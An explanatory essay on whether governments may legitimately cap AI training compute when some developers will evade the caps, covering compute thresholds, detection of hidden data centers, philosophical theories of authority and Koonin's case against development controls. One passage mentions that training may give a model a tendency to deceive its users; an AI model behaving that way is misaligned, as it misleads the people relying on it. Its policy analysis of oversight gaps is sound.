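# May governments limit AI training when some developers will evade the limit?

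## Training limits, evasion and legitimacy

A training limit is a rule that caps, bans, licenses or slows the computations that produce AI models. Some limits are law and others are only proposals. Legislators and researchers aim them at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they fear that those models could do catastrophic harm. But a developer with enough chips, money and secrecy may break any of these limits without anyone noticing. This raises the question of whether a government may impose a limit on everyone when it knows that some will get away with breaking it. The question belongs to political philosophy as much as to AI policy, and older rules such as tax codes and speed limits raise it too.

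### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the network text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the network's predictions with the text that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. A training run is all of this computation, over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model is called inference.

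Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can most easily control. Data and algorithms can be copied freely, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. A few firms control the key steps in making chips, and large-scale training often takes thousands of them in a data center that uses a great deal of power. Compute can also be calculated before training begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, states that it would be better to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. Most proposals therefore use a compute threshold instead,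 an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, permit requirement or ban applies.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For language models engineers use a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. The network uses two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the computer uses about four more to work out how to change each parameter. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those models, N counts only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) notes when applying the formula to a range of public models.

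Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, is long out of date as a model but convenient as arithmetic. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for Meta's training budget. The run was therefore above the 10^25 threshold in European Union law and below the 10^26 threshold that some American states use. Regulators make the same calculation. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one worked example in the European Commission's guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The example's total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP matches the result of 6ND.

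The treaty's drafters estimate that 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-center AI chips commonly used as a unit of computing capacity (one "H100-equivalent" is the capacity of one chip). At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about six weeks to complete a training run the size of Llama 3.1-405B's. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold will cover more models every year.

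Training compute is an incomplete proxy. A developer can get more from a finished model by spending more compute on each answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found that none attaches any duty to inference.

### Reports, permits, caps and bans

The same threshold can trigger different rules. Under a reporting duty, the developer must tell an authority about a training run but may then go ahead, so the duty is a regulation but not a training limit. Under a permit rule, the developer must wait for approval, which the authority can refuse or grant with conditions. A cap forbids every run above a fixed size. A ban forbids a whole class of training regardless of size, permanently or until some condition is met.

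Proposals often combine a licensing requirement with a ban at a higher threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which specify a compute threshold. Two of the four would require a license from 10^25 FLOP and forbid everything above 10^27. The lowest cap, in the proposed treaty, is 10^24. Supporters of a limit therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand about where the prohibition should start.

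The nature of a breach also depends on the kind of rule. A developer that breaks a reporting duty may be doing the same training as a competitor that complies, and its only wrong is failing to report it, whereas exceeding a cap means carrying out a training run that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Evasion and lawful avoidance

Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, so a developer who stays under a threshold is not evading it. *Thomson* (2026), for example, reports the compute used to train the Thomson models, calculated with the hardware method that the EU accepts alongside 6ND. This method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The larger model came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even with every chip at full speed throughout, it would have come to 7.1 × 10^23, far below the threshold of 10^25, so the paper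 concludes that the EU's stricter duties did not apply to the developers, which is how the threshold was meant to work.

Disputes over what to count create a gray area in between. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warned that loose standards invite "creative compliance". Their example concerns money, but the point also applies to compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, a figure that left out the cost of the separate, stronger model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek broke no rule by counting this way, but under a threshold law, a narrow counting convention would let a developer report a small number without lying. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, exempt openly available resources and work done purely to reduce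 risk, and require an itemized report that auditors can check.

A legislature can close that sort of gap by redrafting the rule, but redrafting does not stop evaders, who are already breaking the rule as it stands. Evaders also differ from developers in countries that never adopted the rule, who are not bound by it, and from those who break it openly and challenge the government to respond. "They will just get around it" can refer to any of these groups, but only a breach by someone the rule binds tests whether a government can enforce its own law.

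### Detecting, proving, stopping and punishing

To enforce a training limit, officials have to detect a run, prove that it broke the rule, stop it (or stop the use of what it produced) and punish those responsible. Evaders can escape at each step, so the failures compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors detect 80 percent of illegal runs and can prove 75 percent of the cases they detect. Then 40 percent of evaders escape punishment, and only a fine of more than about 1.7 times the profit will deter a developer who weighs the expected fine against the expected profit.

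The best public figures are on detection, and they show a real but incomplete capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, used Epoch AI's data to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. (The unit is probably the H100-equivalent rather than the physical chip: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.) This tracing is imprecise because, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ownership figures are estimates based on company earnings, analysts' research and press reports. They also show only who owns the chips, not where the chips are.

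Most of the other 4.5 million chips are not secret. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers whom Epoch AI does not separate by company, and smaller cloud firms, state-backed projects and research laboratories probably hold much of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million are unaccounted for, which gives a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is high, because at the treaty drafters' rate a million H100s working together would pass 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day. Nobody suggests, though, that all the missing chips are in one place.

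Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had identified data centers housing 15 percent of the chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the coverage at 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The catalog draws mostly on public sources and concentrates on large sites, so a data center may be missing only because the compilers have not got to it yet.

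Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because the cooling equipment at that scale is easy to recognize. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

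All this assumes that owners are not trying to hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if owners are, inspectors cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger size would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt line rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also expect detection to get harder as algorithms improve, because dangerous models will need less compute. The threshold will then have to fall to keep covering those models, and the facilities that matter will shrink toward sizes that are hard to detect. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because so few factories can make them that inspectors could follow each chip from the production line.

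Registration rules also have a gap. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated in May that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds using hardware that falls below proposed registration thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the study, described the cost of doing so as unappealing but not prohibitive in its *Summary* (2026). Stronger registration rules would raise that cost.

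It is hard to prove how much compute a developer used to train a model. A satellite image of a data center doesn't show what its chips are computing, and governments mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but when Epoch AI tried this on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. Such estimates are good enough for research, but a prosecutor would want stronger evidence.

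Stopping a training run is easy in a monitored facility, where an inspector can have the power cut. It is much harder in a hidden facility, and harder still on another state's territory. The run also has to be stopped before the model is released. Sastry and colleagues point out that trained models are far more difficult to restrict than chips, and once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it is too late to stop it. The developer can still be punished, which may deter others, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what penalty would be enough. How much evasion matters depends largely on the limit's purpose. A few undetected runs make little difference if the aim is to slow the field as a whole, but if a single run could be catastrophic, fining the developer afterwards would not undo the harm.

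### Five meanings of "legitimate"

If a legislature caps AI training at 10^26 FLOP, someone who objects that the cap is illegitimate could mean at least five things.

Calling a cap on AI training illegitimate could mean that it is illegal, which is a question for the courts. A cap is illegal if the legislature lacked the power to pass it, skipped a required procedure, or violated a constitutional right.

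Calling the cap illegitimate could mean that it lacks moral justification, so the state does wrong in making and enforcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) distinguishes moral justification from a more demanding idea, that the state is entitled to obedience. A state might be justified in enforcing a rule even if nobody has a duty to follow it. To be entitled to obedience, the state must be able to create a duty by issuing the rule, as when a speed limit of 55 miles per hour obliges drivers to keep to 55. Some philosophers say a state has a "right to rule" only if it is justified in making and enforcing its rules, can create duties, and has a claim on its subjects that they respect its rule.

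The objector might instead be making the factual claim that developers do not obey the cap. Philosophers say a government has de facto authority when people generally follow its rules because enough of them think it is entitled to make rules. Or the objector might mean that the public does not accept the cap. Many scholars outside political philosophy, following the sociologist Max Weber, call a government "legitimate" if its citizens mostly accept its authority, whether or not they are right to.

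Almost any combination of these can hold without the rest. A cap might be lawful and popular but still unjust. A developer might grant that the state may enforce the cap, and pay the fine without complaint, but deny that it ever had a duty to comply. Undetected evasion counts directly against only one of the five, obedience in practice. The dispute is over whether it also counts against the moral right to make and enforce the rule.

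On the full-enforcement view, a government may limit AI training only if it can stop all or very nearly all breaches, whereas on the partial-enforcement view, a limit can be legitimate even though some breaches will succeed.

Both are claims about what a government has the right to do, but many criticisms of training limits are not. An engineer who calls a cap useless because developers will evade it is predicting its effects, and could consistently believe that the legislature had the right to pass it.

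## Does authority depend on enforcement? The philosophical arguments

Many philosophers have thought that a government that cannot enforce its rules has no right to be obeyed. The full-enforcement view is a much stricter version of that idea. To judge it, we need to know how much enforcement these philosophers required, and whether they required it of a government's laws as a whole or of each law.

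### Why a ruler without power loses authority

The most forceful argument that authority depends on enforcement is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after a decade of civil war in England and its neighbors. Hobbes thought that without government, people may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, and the result is war. They would all be safer if they all gave up some of this freedom, but whoever goes first has no assurance that the others will follow. Hobbes held that nobody has a duty to go first, because that would be to "expose himself to prey". The agreement starts to bind people once a common power over them has "right and force sufficient to compel performance", since it is then no longer reasonable to fear that the others will cheat. As he put it, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". For the same reason, subjects owe the sovereign obedience only as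 long as he has the power to protect them.

In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen asked what makes a legal rule valid, or binding as law. He answered that a higher rule must authorize it. That rule rests on a higher one still, and the chain ends with the constitution and the assumption, which he called the "basic norm", that people ought to follow it. Validity therefore does not come from power. A bandit may be able to take someone's money, but his order to hand it over binds nobody, whereas a properly authorized official can bind people over whom he has no actual power. Yet after a successful revolution, lawyers stop treating the old constitution as law, however properly its founders adopted it. Kelsen therefore made effectiveness a condition of validity, but not the reason for it. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, a chapter of a later book, he compared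 effectiveness to food, which a man needs to stay alive even though being alive is not the same thing as eating.

Kelsen was writing about legal validity and thought that a law could have any content, so his theory supports no conclusion about moral right without an added moral premise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz did write about moral right. His "normal justification thesis", set out in detail in Kenneth Himma's *The Nature of Authority* (2024), is that people should usually accept an authority if its directives would guide them better than their own judgment toward what they already have reason to do. Drivers at a busy junction do better by obeying the signals than by each working out who should go first, but only if the other drivers obey them too. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accordingly saw a strong case for holding that no political authority is legitimate unless people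 largely follow it. Much of the justification for having a government is that it can coordinate people and get them out of situations in which each gains by cheating and all end up worse off.

The idea that authority depends on enforcement is most plausible in the case of a government in exile. Richard Dagger, in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* (2018), imagines usurpers who drive the rightful rulers into a remote territory, so that nobody at home can follow the rulers' directives. Unless the exiles find a way back, their authority will dwindle. Dagger concludes that a rightful claim to rule implies "some degree" of power to rule in practice.

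### The strict argument

It takes several more steps to get from there to the full-enforcement view. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A government has authority only if it is effective.
2. A government is effective only if it stops all, or very nearly all, breaches.
3. Whatever effectiveness a government needs overall, it also needs for each rule separately.
4. The government cannot stop all, or very nearly all, breaches of this rule.
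5. A government may enforce a rule only if it had the authority to make it.

Therefore the government may not enforce this rule, even against the people it catches.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 is a factual claim, and it is plainly true of most laws. This is a problem for the argument's supporters, because the argument would undermine the laws against burglary and speeding as well as whichever rule they want to attack.

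Premise 1 is the one with distinguished supporters, but it is disputed. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen objected to Dagger that having a right to rule differs from managing to exercise it, much as the owner of a stolen bicycle still owns it. Dagger conceded that this is strictly correct but replied that the two are not completely separate in practice. If van der Vossen is right, the strict argument fails at its first premise, but it is more instructive to grant the premise and examine the rest of the argument.

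### How much is enough

Hobbes does not accept premise 2, though he is the philosopher most likely to. He says people may fall back on their own strength if the common power is "not great enough for our security", and he explains what he means by enough when he discusses how many people must band together for defense. He sets no fixed number, and says the group is large enough when an enemy no longer sees an advantage obvious enough to tempt him to attack. This is a standard of deterrence, which a group can meet even though someone rash may still attack.

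Hobbes also expected a good deal of crime under a functioning sovereign, and wrote a chapter on it. Some people break the law because they think their schemes are too subtle for anyone to notice. Hobbes considers theirs a lesser crime than that of someone who trusts in his own strength to resist the officers, because the fear that makes a man hide will make him more obedient later. He also considers a crime less serious where offenders have often gone unpunished, since a sovereign who has given people hope of impunity shares the blame when they act on it. But he distinguishes what reduces a crime from what excuses it altogether, and holds that past impunity only reduces it.

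Hobbes considers something close to the strict argument and treats it as an error in reasoning. He lists the thought that justice is "but a vain word" among the false principles that lead people into crime. He says they pick it up from watching powerful men break through "the cobweb laws of their country" while weaker offenders are punished.

Some of Hobbes's remarks are harder to reconcile with partial enforcement. He says that before anyone can speak of justice, there must be a power to compel people "equally" to keep their agreements, through fear of a punishment greater than what they expect to gain by breaking them. He later adds that a harm smaller than the gain is the "price" of the crime, not a punishment. On a strict reading, a law that leaves some people expecting to profit from breaking it fails as a law for those people. But Hobbes's remedy is a larger penalty. He compares the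 gain with the punishment and does not require that every offender be punished. No penalty could deter everyone anyway, because some people will wrongly believe that they can't be caught.

Other philosophers do not require perfect enforcement either. Kelsen requires that officials and subjects "by and large" apply and obey the rules of the legal order. Raz, in a passage that Himma quotes, requires an authority to be effective in imposing its will on "many" of those over whom it claims authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes and David Hume require a state to secure "sufficient" peace and public benefit. The encyclopedia adds that most theorists set more demanding conditions for legitimacy. Those extra conditions are things like consent, which more policing would not help to meet.

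John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist, defined a legal duty by the threat behind it, yet he required the least enforcement. As the same encyclopedia's *Legal Obligation and Authority* explains, Austin thought a command created a duty if disobedience carried some risk of suffering for it, however small.

Kelsen also argues that it must be possible to break a rule, because a rule that orders people to do what the laws of nature will make them do anyway is meaningless. A supporter of full enforcement can accept this, since people could still break a rule even if the police caught everyone who did. The argument therefore does not establish how many breaches a government may tolerate.

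A better defense of premise 2 starts from Himma's own formula. Himma holds that every authoritative command has a threat behind it, and that the threat must be reasonably designed to deter enough disobedience for the system to "minimally achieve its ends". A teacher's threat of a failing grade, for example, is sufficient if it lets the teacher evaluate the students. Himma says he is describing what authority is, and that his book is not concerned with whether it is morally legitimate. But if a moral philosopher borrowed the formula, how much deterrence is enough would depend on the system's ends. Some rules exist to prevent a harm that a single breach can cause, and for those rules, deterring enough disobedience seems to mean deterring all of it.

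This reply is the best argument for moving from "enough" to "all", but it falls short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening without a rule and a 2 percent chance with it. Most people would think the rule had achieved a great deal, even though it had not made anyone certain of safety. "Enough" could mean "all" only if nothing short of certainty were worth having, and hardly anyone believes that about other dangers. The reply does show that the tolerable amount of evasion can be very small where a breach does enormous harm. But that conclusion is about particular rules and their purposes, whereas premise 2 is supposed to hold for government in general.

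### From the legal system to the single rule

Kelsen tests premise 3 with a thief who gets away. The law requires judges to punish every thief, but no judge can punish this one because nobody has caught him. Kelsen thinks the rule against theft is obviously still valid, because the thief has violated it, which he could not have done if it did not apply to him. In *General Theory of Law and State*, a rule is valid if the legal order to which it belongs is, on the whole, effective.

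Kelsen's later text adds a condition for individual rules, but a very weak one. A rule stays valid if it is ineffective only in exceptional cases, and it can lose its validity if nobody ever obeys or applies it, which lawyers call desuetude. Kelsen gives no precise minimum between these two cases, and he does not say what happens to a rule that people break half the time. The strict argument requires the minimum for a single rule to be as high as possible, but Kelsen's is clearly much lower than his minimum for the legal system.

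The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart disagreed with Kelsen on much else but reached a similar position in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart saw no necessary connection between a particular rule's validity and its effectiveness, unless the legal system itself provides that long-ignored rules lapse. If a legislature adopted such a provision, old statutes would lapse because of that legislature's own law, not because of the nature of authority.

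Hobbes gives premise 3 a little more support. He mostly ties obedience to the sovereign's power in general, and says that crime ceases when sovereign power ceases. But he also excuses people in particular cases where protection fails. A man under attack may kill his attacker, because the law "cannot arrive time enough to his assistance", and a captive may obey the enemy who holds him. So when the state fails to protect someone in a particular case, that failure can release him from a particular law even though the state survives.

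Hobbes would excuse someone for breaking a rule that rivals are secretly breaking only if the person feared bodily harm and had no other escape. He does not excuse a man who kills someone he expects to attack him later, since the man had time to ask the sovereign for protection. A business that loses customers to a cheating rival is not in bodily danger, and it has time to complain to the authorities. Even when the excuse applies, it covers only the person in danger, and the law still binds everyone else, including the attacker.

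Raz comes closest to judging rules one at a time, because he thought a government may have legitimate authority over some people on some matters and lack it elsewhere. An expert pharmacologist, for example, might have no reason to defer to the government about drug safety. On this view a single rule can lack authority while the government keeps it, and evasion might be the cause. If so many people ignored traffic signals that stopping at a red light no longer helped anyone cross safely, drivers would lose their reason to defer to the signals. But the signals would lose their authority because they had become useless, and rules usually stay useful long after the first few people get away with breaking them.

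Philosophers disagree about premise 5, the remaining premise. Ronald Dworkin thought that a general policy of coercion could hardly be justified unless the law was, in general, a source of genuine obligations. Robert Ladenson, whose account Dagger criticizes, thought the right to rule was a justification for using force, rather like self-defense, and need not give subjects any duty to obey. He argued that a government's coercion is justified because the government has power and people accept its use of that power. If he is right, a government could punish an offender who had never had a duty to obey. Raz objected that a justified use of force is not yet authority, and *Legal Obligation and Authority* points out that legal officials do not think people are free to dodge penalties when they can. The strict argument has already failed at premises 2 and 3, so assessing it does not require settling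 this disagreement.

All of these philosophers accept that a law can be legitimate or valid even if some people break it and go unpunished. So none of them holds the strict version, not even Hobbes, whom its defenders would be most likely to quote.

### What punishment does for people who would obey anyway

Hart's criticism of Austin partly explains why enforcement matters even if a duty can exist without full enforcement. In Hart's account, sanctions normally reinforce duties that people already have. A country's highest court has a duty to apply the law although no one will punish the judges if they fail, so a duty cannot consist in liability to a penalty. Paying a fine also does not give someone permission to do what the law forbids, as an English court once told a litigant.

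Hart thought most people would keep sensible rules voluntarily, from habit, conscience or a grasp of the long-term benefits. But he thought rules still need sanctions, because without them those who obey willingly would be sacrificed to those who don't. He wrote that reason calls for "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system". Hobbes had the same worry about going first, but Hart applies it to a society where most people are decent.

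John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), went further and supposed that everyone shares a sense of justice and wants to do their part. Even then, each person may suspect that some others are shirking and be tempted to shirk too, and general awareness of that temptation can cause the arrangement to collapse. Rawls called this the problem of assurance. A public system of penalties solves it by removing the grounds for suspicion, and if the system works well, the government may seldom have to punish anyone.

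Assurance that others are following a rule can survive some evasion, but it can fail once evasion passes a threshold. Suppose each of 100 firms will follow a costly rule as long as it believes at least 80 are following it. If ten firms cheat, the other 90 have no reason to stop. If 25 cheat and the others find out, the remaining 75 stop too, and the rule collapses even though three-quarters of the firms were willing to follow it. Real firms would have different thresholds, so the collapse would probably be more gradual. Still, the example shows why a government may be able to tolerate modest evasion but have good reason to worry about slightly more.

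The same reasoning can also count against a government. *Legal Obligation and Authority* reports the argument that a legal system unable to solve the assurance problem would act unjustly if it demanded obedience, since it could not promise the law-abiding that cheats would not take them for "suckers". Anyone who defends partial enforcement by appealing to Hart and Rawls must therefore also accept that, below some level of enforcement, a government should not demand obedience.

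### American federal taxes

Taxation is a good test because nearly everyone has experienced it and the government estimates how much tax goes unpaid. The US tax agency, the IRS (2024), projected that Americans paid about 85 percent of the federal tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Late payments and enforcement would eventually raise the total to 86.9 percent, leaving $606 billion that the agency never expected to collect. The agency delayed an update due in fall 2025, and the 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

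Some of the missing money comes from taxpayers who make honest mistakes, or who declare what they owe and then fail to pay it, rather than from evasion. In its September 2026 report *Tax Fraud*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that fraud costs the government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The steady compliance rate is also weak evidence that taxpayers have remained as honest as before. The IRS projected the 2022 figure largely from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, so it might well have missed any decline in honesty since then.

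The burden is also very uneven, which the average doesn't show. Barry Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that taxpayers report their wages with 99 percent accuracy. Employers withhold tax from wages and report them to the government, so employees have little opportunity to misreport them. The misreporting rate is about 55 percent for income that third parties report little or not at all, such as some farm, rental and small-business income. An employee and a landlord may owe the same amount by law, but the government can reliably collect it only from the employee.

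If a government's authority depended on catching every violator, the IRS would have no right to collect taxes from anyone. Few people believe that. Philosophical anarchists deny that citizens have a general duty to obey the law, but for reasons unrelated to incomplete enforcement. Robert Paul Wolff thought authority was incompatible with each person's duty to decide for himself, and A. John Simmons thinks nobody has yet produced a successful argument for a general duty to obey.

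The tax example does not justify every rule that some people evade. A dollar of tax funds a dollar of roads or pensions whether or not the landlord pays, so 85 percent compliance yields roughly 85 percent of the benefit. Other rules can fail because of a single violator. If a town bans a pesticide to protect a river and one farm keeps using enough of it to kill the fish, the other farmers have given up crops without saving the fish.

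### Three objections that do not demand perfection

The farmers could also object that the ban achieves nothing. This is the simplest of the surviving objections, and it doesn't depend on the strict argument. Coercion needs a justification because it costs money, restricts people's freedom, and sometimes sends them to prison. A government should not keep a rule that imposes those burdens and does no good. To tell whether a rule does any good, we should compare it with what would have happened without it. Critics often compare it with perfect compliance instead, and by that standard the federal tax system fails by $606 billion. Even a critic who makes the right comparison needs the further premise that a government wrongs people by imposing useless rules.

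A rule may do some good and still burden the honest for the benefit of the evaders. The honest might complain, and so might an evader who is caught while others escape, but their cases are very different. Ernest van den Haag and Stephen Nathanson argued about people who are caught while others escape in the 1970s and 1980s, in a dispute over the death penalty. Van den Haag, who supported it, held that guilt is personal. If a murderer deserves a punishment, another murderer's escape does not make him deserve it any less. The escape is a failure of justice only in the case of the man who got away. Nathanson, who opposed the death penalty, answered that it matters why the others escaped. If officials choose whom to punish by race or wealth, the people they punish have a legitimate grievance, even if they are all guilty.

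Nathanson's point is about selection on bad grounds, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. His argument does little to help an offender whom inspectors caught because he was careless or unlucky. A tax agency treats the evaders it finds fairly if it audits at random, even though it misses most of the others, but not if it audits only the government's critics. So partial enforcement does not in itself wrong those who get caught, but it gives officials more room to choose their targets, and they have to be able to explain the choice.

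The honest complier has a stronger objection, because van den Haag's reply does not apply to someone who has done nothing to deserve a penalty but bears a burden anyway. The evader may also benefit from the complier's restraint. A fishing crew that keeps to its quota leaves more fish for the crew that ignores it. Without a quota, both could fish freely, so a badly enforced quota can leave the honest crew worse off than no quota at all. A government can respond by enforcing the quota better, compensating those who keep to it, or asking less of them. If it will do none of these things, the objection may be decisive.

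In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law. The last is a mismatch between the rules he announces and what his officials actually do. Fuller saw a kind of bargain in which a government tells citizens which rules to follow and assures them that it will judge them by those same rules. If it breaks that assurance completely, citizens no longer have grounds for a duty to obey. A ministry creates this mismatch if it announces a strict limit and quietly decides never to inspect anyone, but a thief who outwits an honest police force does not. Fuller held that complete failure on any of the eight counts meant there was no legal system at all, but he thought lesser failures were a matter of degree and perfect legality was something to aspire to.

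Hobbes had noticed much the same thing about dueling. The law of his day made it a capital crime, yet a man who refused a challenge could expect contempt and might be denied a military post, sometimes by the sovereign himself. Hobbes thought the ruler's hypocrisy reduced the guilt of a man who accepted a challenge, though it did not remove it, so punishing him with full severity was unreasonable. He advised rulers not to "countenance anything obliquely which directly they forbid".

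Finally, a rule can make people believe they are safe when they are not. Hobbes argues that civil law takes away a person's liberty to protect himself wherever he can safely wait for the law to protect him. If that protection is missing, he has given up his defenses for nothing. For example, a town might close its fire station after passing a strict fire code. If builders ignore the code, the residents would have been safer without it. Weak enforcement alone does not establish this objection, because a critic also has to show that people believe the rule protects them, that they drop other precautions because of it, and that those precautions protected them more than the rule does.

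A government can help keep citizens from feeling safer than they are by publishing how often people break its rules, as the IRS does. But this can also weaken citizens' assurance that others are complying. In Rawls's account, citizens follow the rules because they trust that others do too, so an honest report of widespread cheating might lead them to stop.

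## The case against limiting development: Steven Koonin's 2026 paper

Many critics of training limits think a limit would do no good, which would make it hard to justify. Steven Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for this view. Koonin is a physicist who was Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy and now works at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. He accepts that people have good reason to worry about advanced AI, but argues that attempts to stop its development will fail and that some would do more harm than making no attempt.

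### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin thinks rules on the use of AI can work but controls on its development will fail. A government regulates use when it tells a bank how it may use a model to decide on loans, or a hospital how it may use one in diagnosis. He notes that Europe and some American states already have such rules. A bank has to follow the lending rules of the country where it lends. A government regulates development when it tries to control which models people build. But institutions in dozens of countries are working on more capable models, researchers publish the methods, and computing power is on general sale, so no country can decide alone what AI will be able to do. He complains that people who talk of "regulating AI" as one project make controls on development look more feasible than they are.

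Rules on use are not enough, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, which its later users will have little chance of noticing. Rules on use are also not always lighter than rules on development. Under a Texas bill that the paper examines, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

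### Three obstacles

Koonin begins with verification, comparing AI with nuclear and biological weapons. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs large plants and rare materials. Satellites, seismic monitors and air samples can detect much of this activity, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has something to inspect. Biological weapons are harder to detect, because a good laboratory may be enough to make them, but they leave some traces. DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a state that vaccinates its own population against an unusual disease may be preparing to release it. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, writing that a national AI program has no "unique observable footprint". Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and a data center training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

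Koonin also doubts that states would keep their promises even if others could check. In his reading of history, states comply with agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect otherwise. His main example is climate policy, where governments signed agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris and then withdrew, revised their targets or kept emitting. A state that held back AI could lose military power as well as money, so he expects states to be more tempted to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise attribute the heavy investment by the United States and China to the power that AI could give a state.

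But a treaty that some states break may still achieve something, as *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues about biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated the ban on a large scale, yet almost no state would admit to having such weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. This probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs. Koonin himself says that nuclear nonproliferation slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it. Many training limits aim only to slow AI, so their supporters can find this precedent encouraging.

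The last obstacle is that AI is useful. A government that held AI back would ask its citizens to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Koonin doubts that any administration could resist pressure for long from the doctors, farmers and teachers who would benefit from AI. He adds that Americans who object to AI mostly object to how it is used, not to the country's position at the frontier.

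Polls fit that last claim poorly. An AP-NORC survey quoted by the blogger josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* found in October that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. But respondents give nothing up by telling a pollster this, and Koonin's prediction is about what voters would tolerate after years of forgoing new medicines. Under a cap, voters would keep the benefits of existing models, but missing further improvements might still be a large loss.

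### The open society's disadvantage

Koonin's strongest argument combines the difficulty of checking compliance with the temptation to cheat. Suppose an open country and a closed one agree to limit training. In the open country, researchers publish, employees talk to journalists and courts can order companies to hand over documents. Its government would find a breach hard to hide, so it would mostly comply, and everyone could see that it did. Outsiders could not tell whether the closed country was complying, so it could cheat and gain on the open one. Koonin thinks the governments most likely to cheat are the ones whose AI development is most worrying, so in his view the agreement would restrain the country that worries him less.

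Koonin says that slowing Western developers without equally slowing others is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". The open country is like a fishing crew that keeps to its quota while a rival crew ignores it. But a rival country may gain a military advantage, and no authority above both countries can enforce the limit. The argument therefore implies that a limit could make the world more dangerous, as well as being futile.

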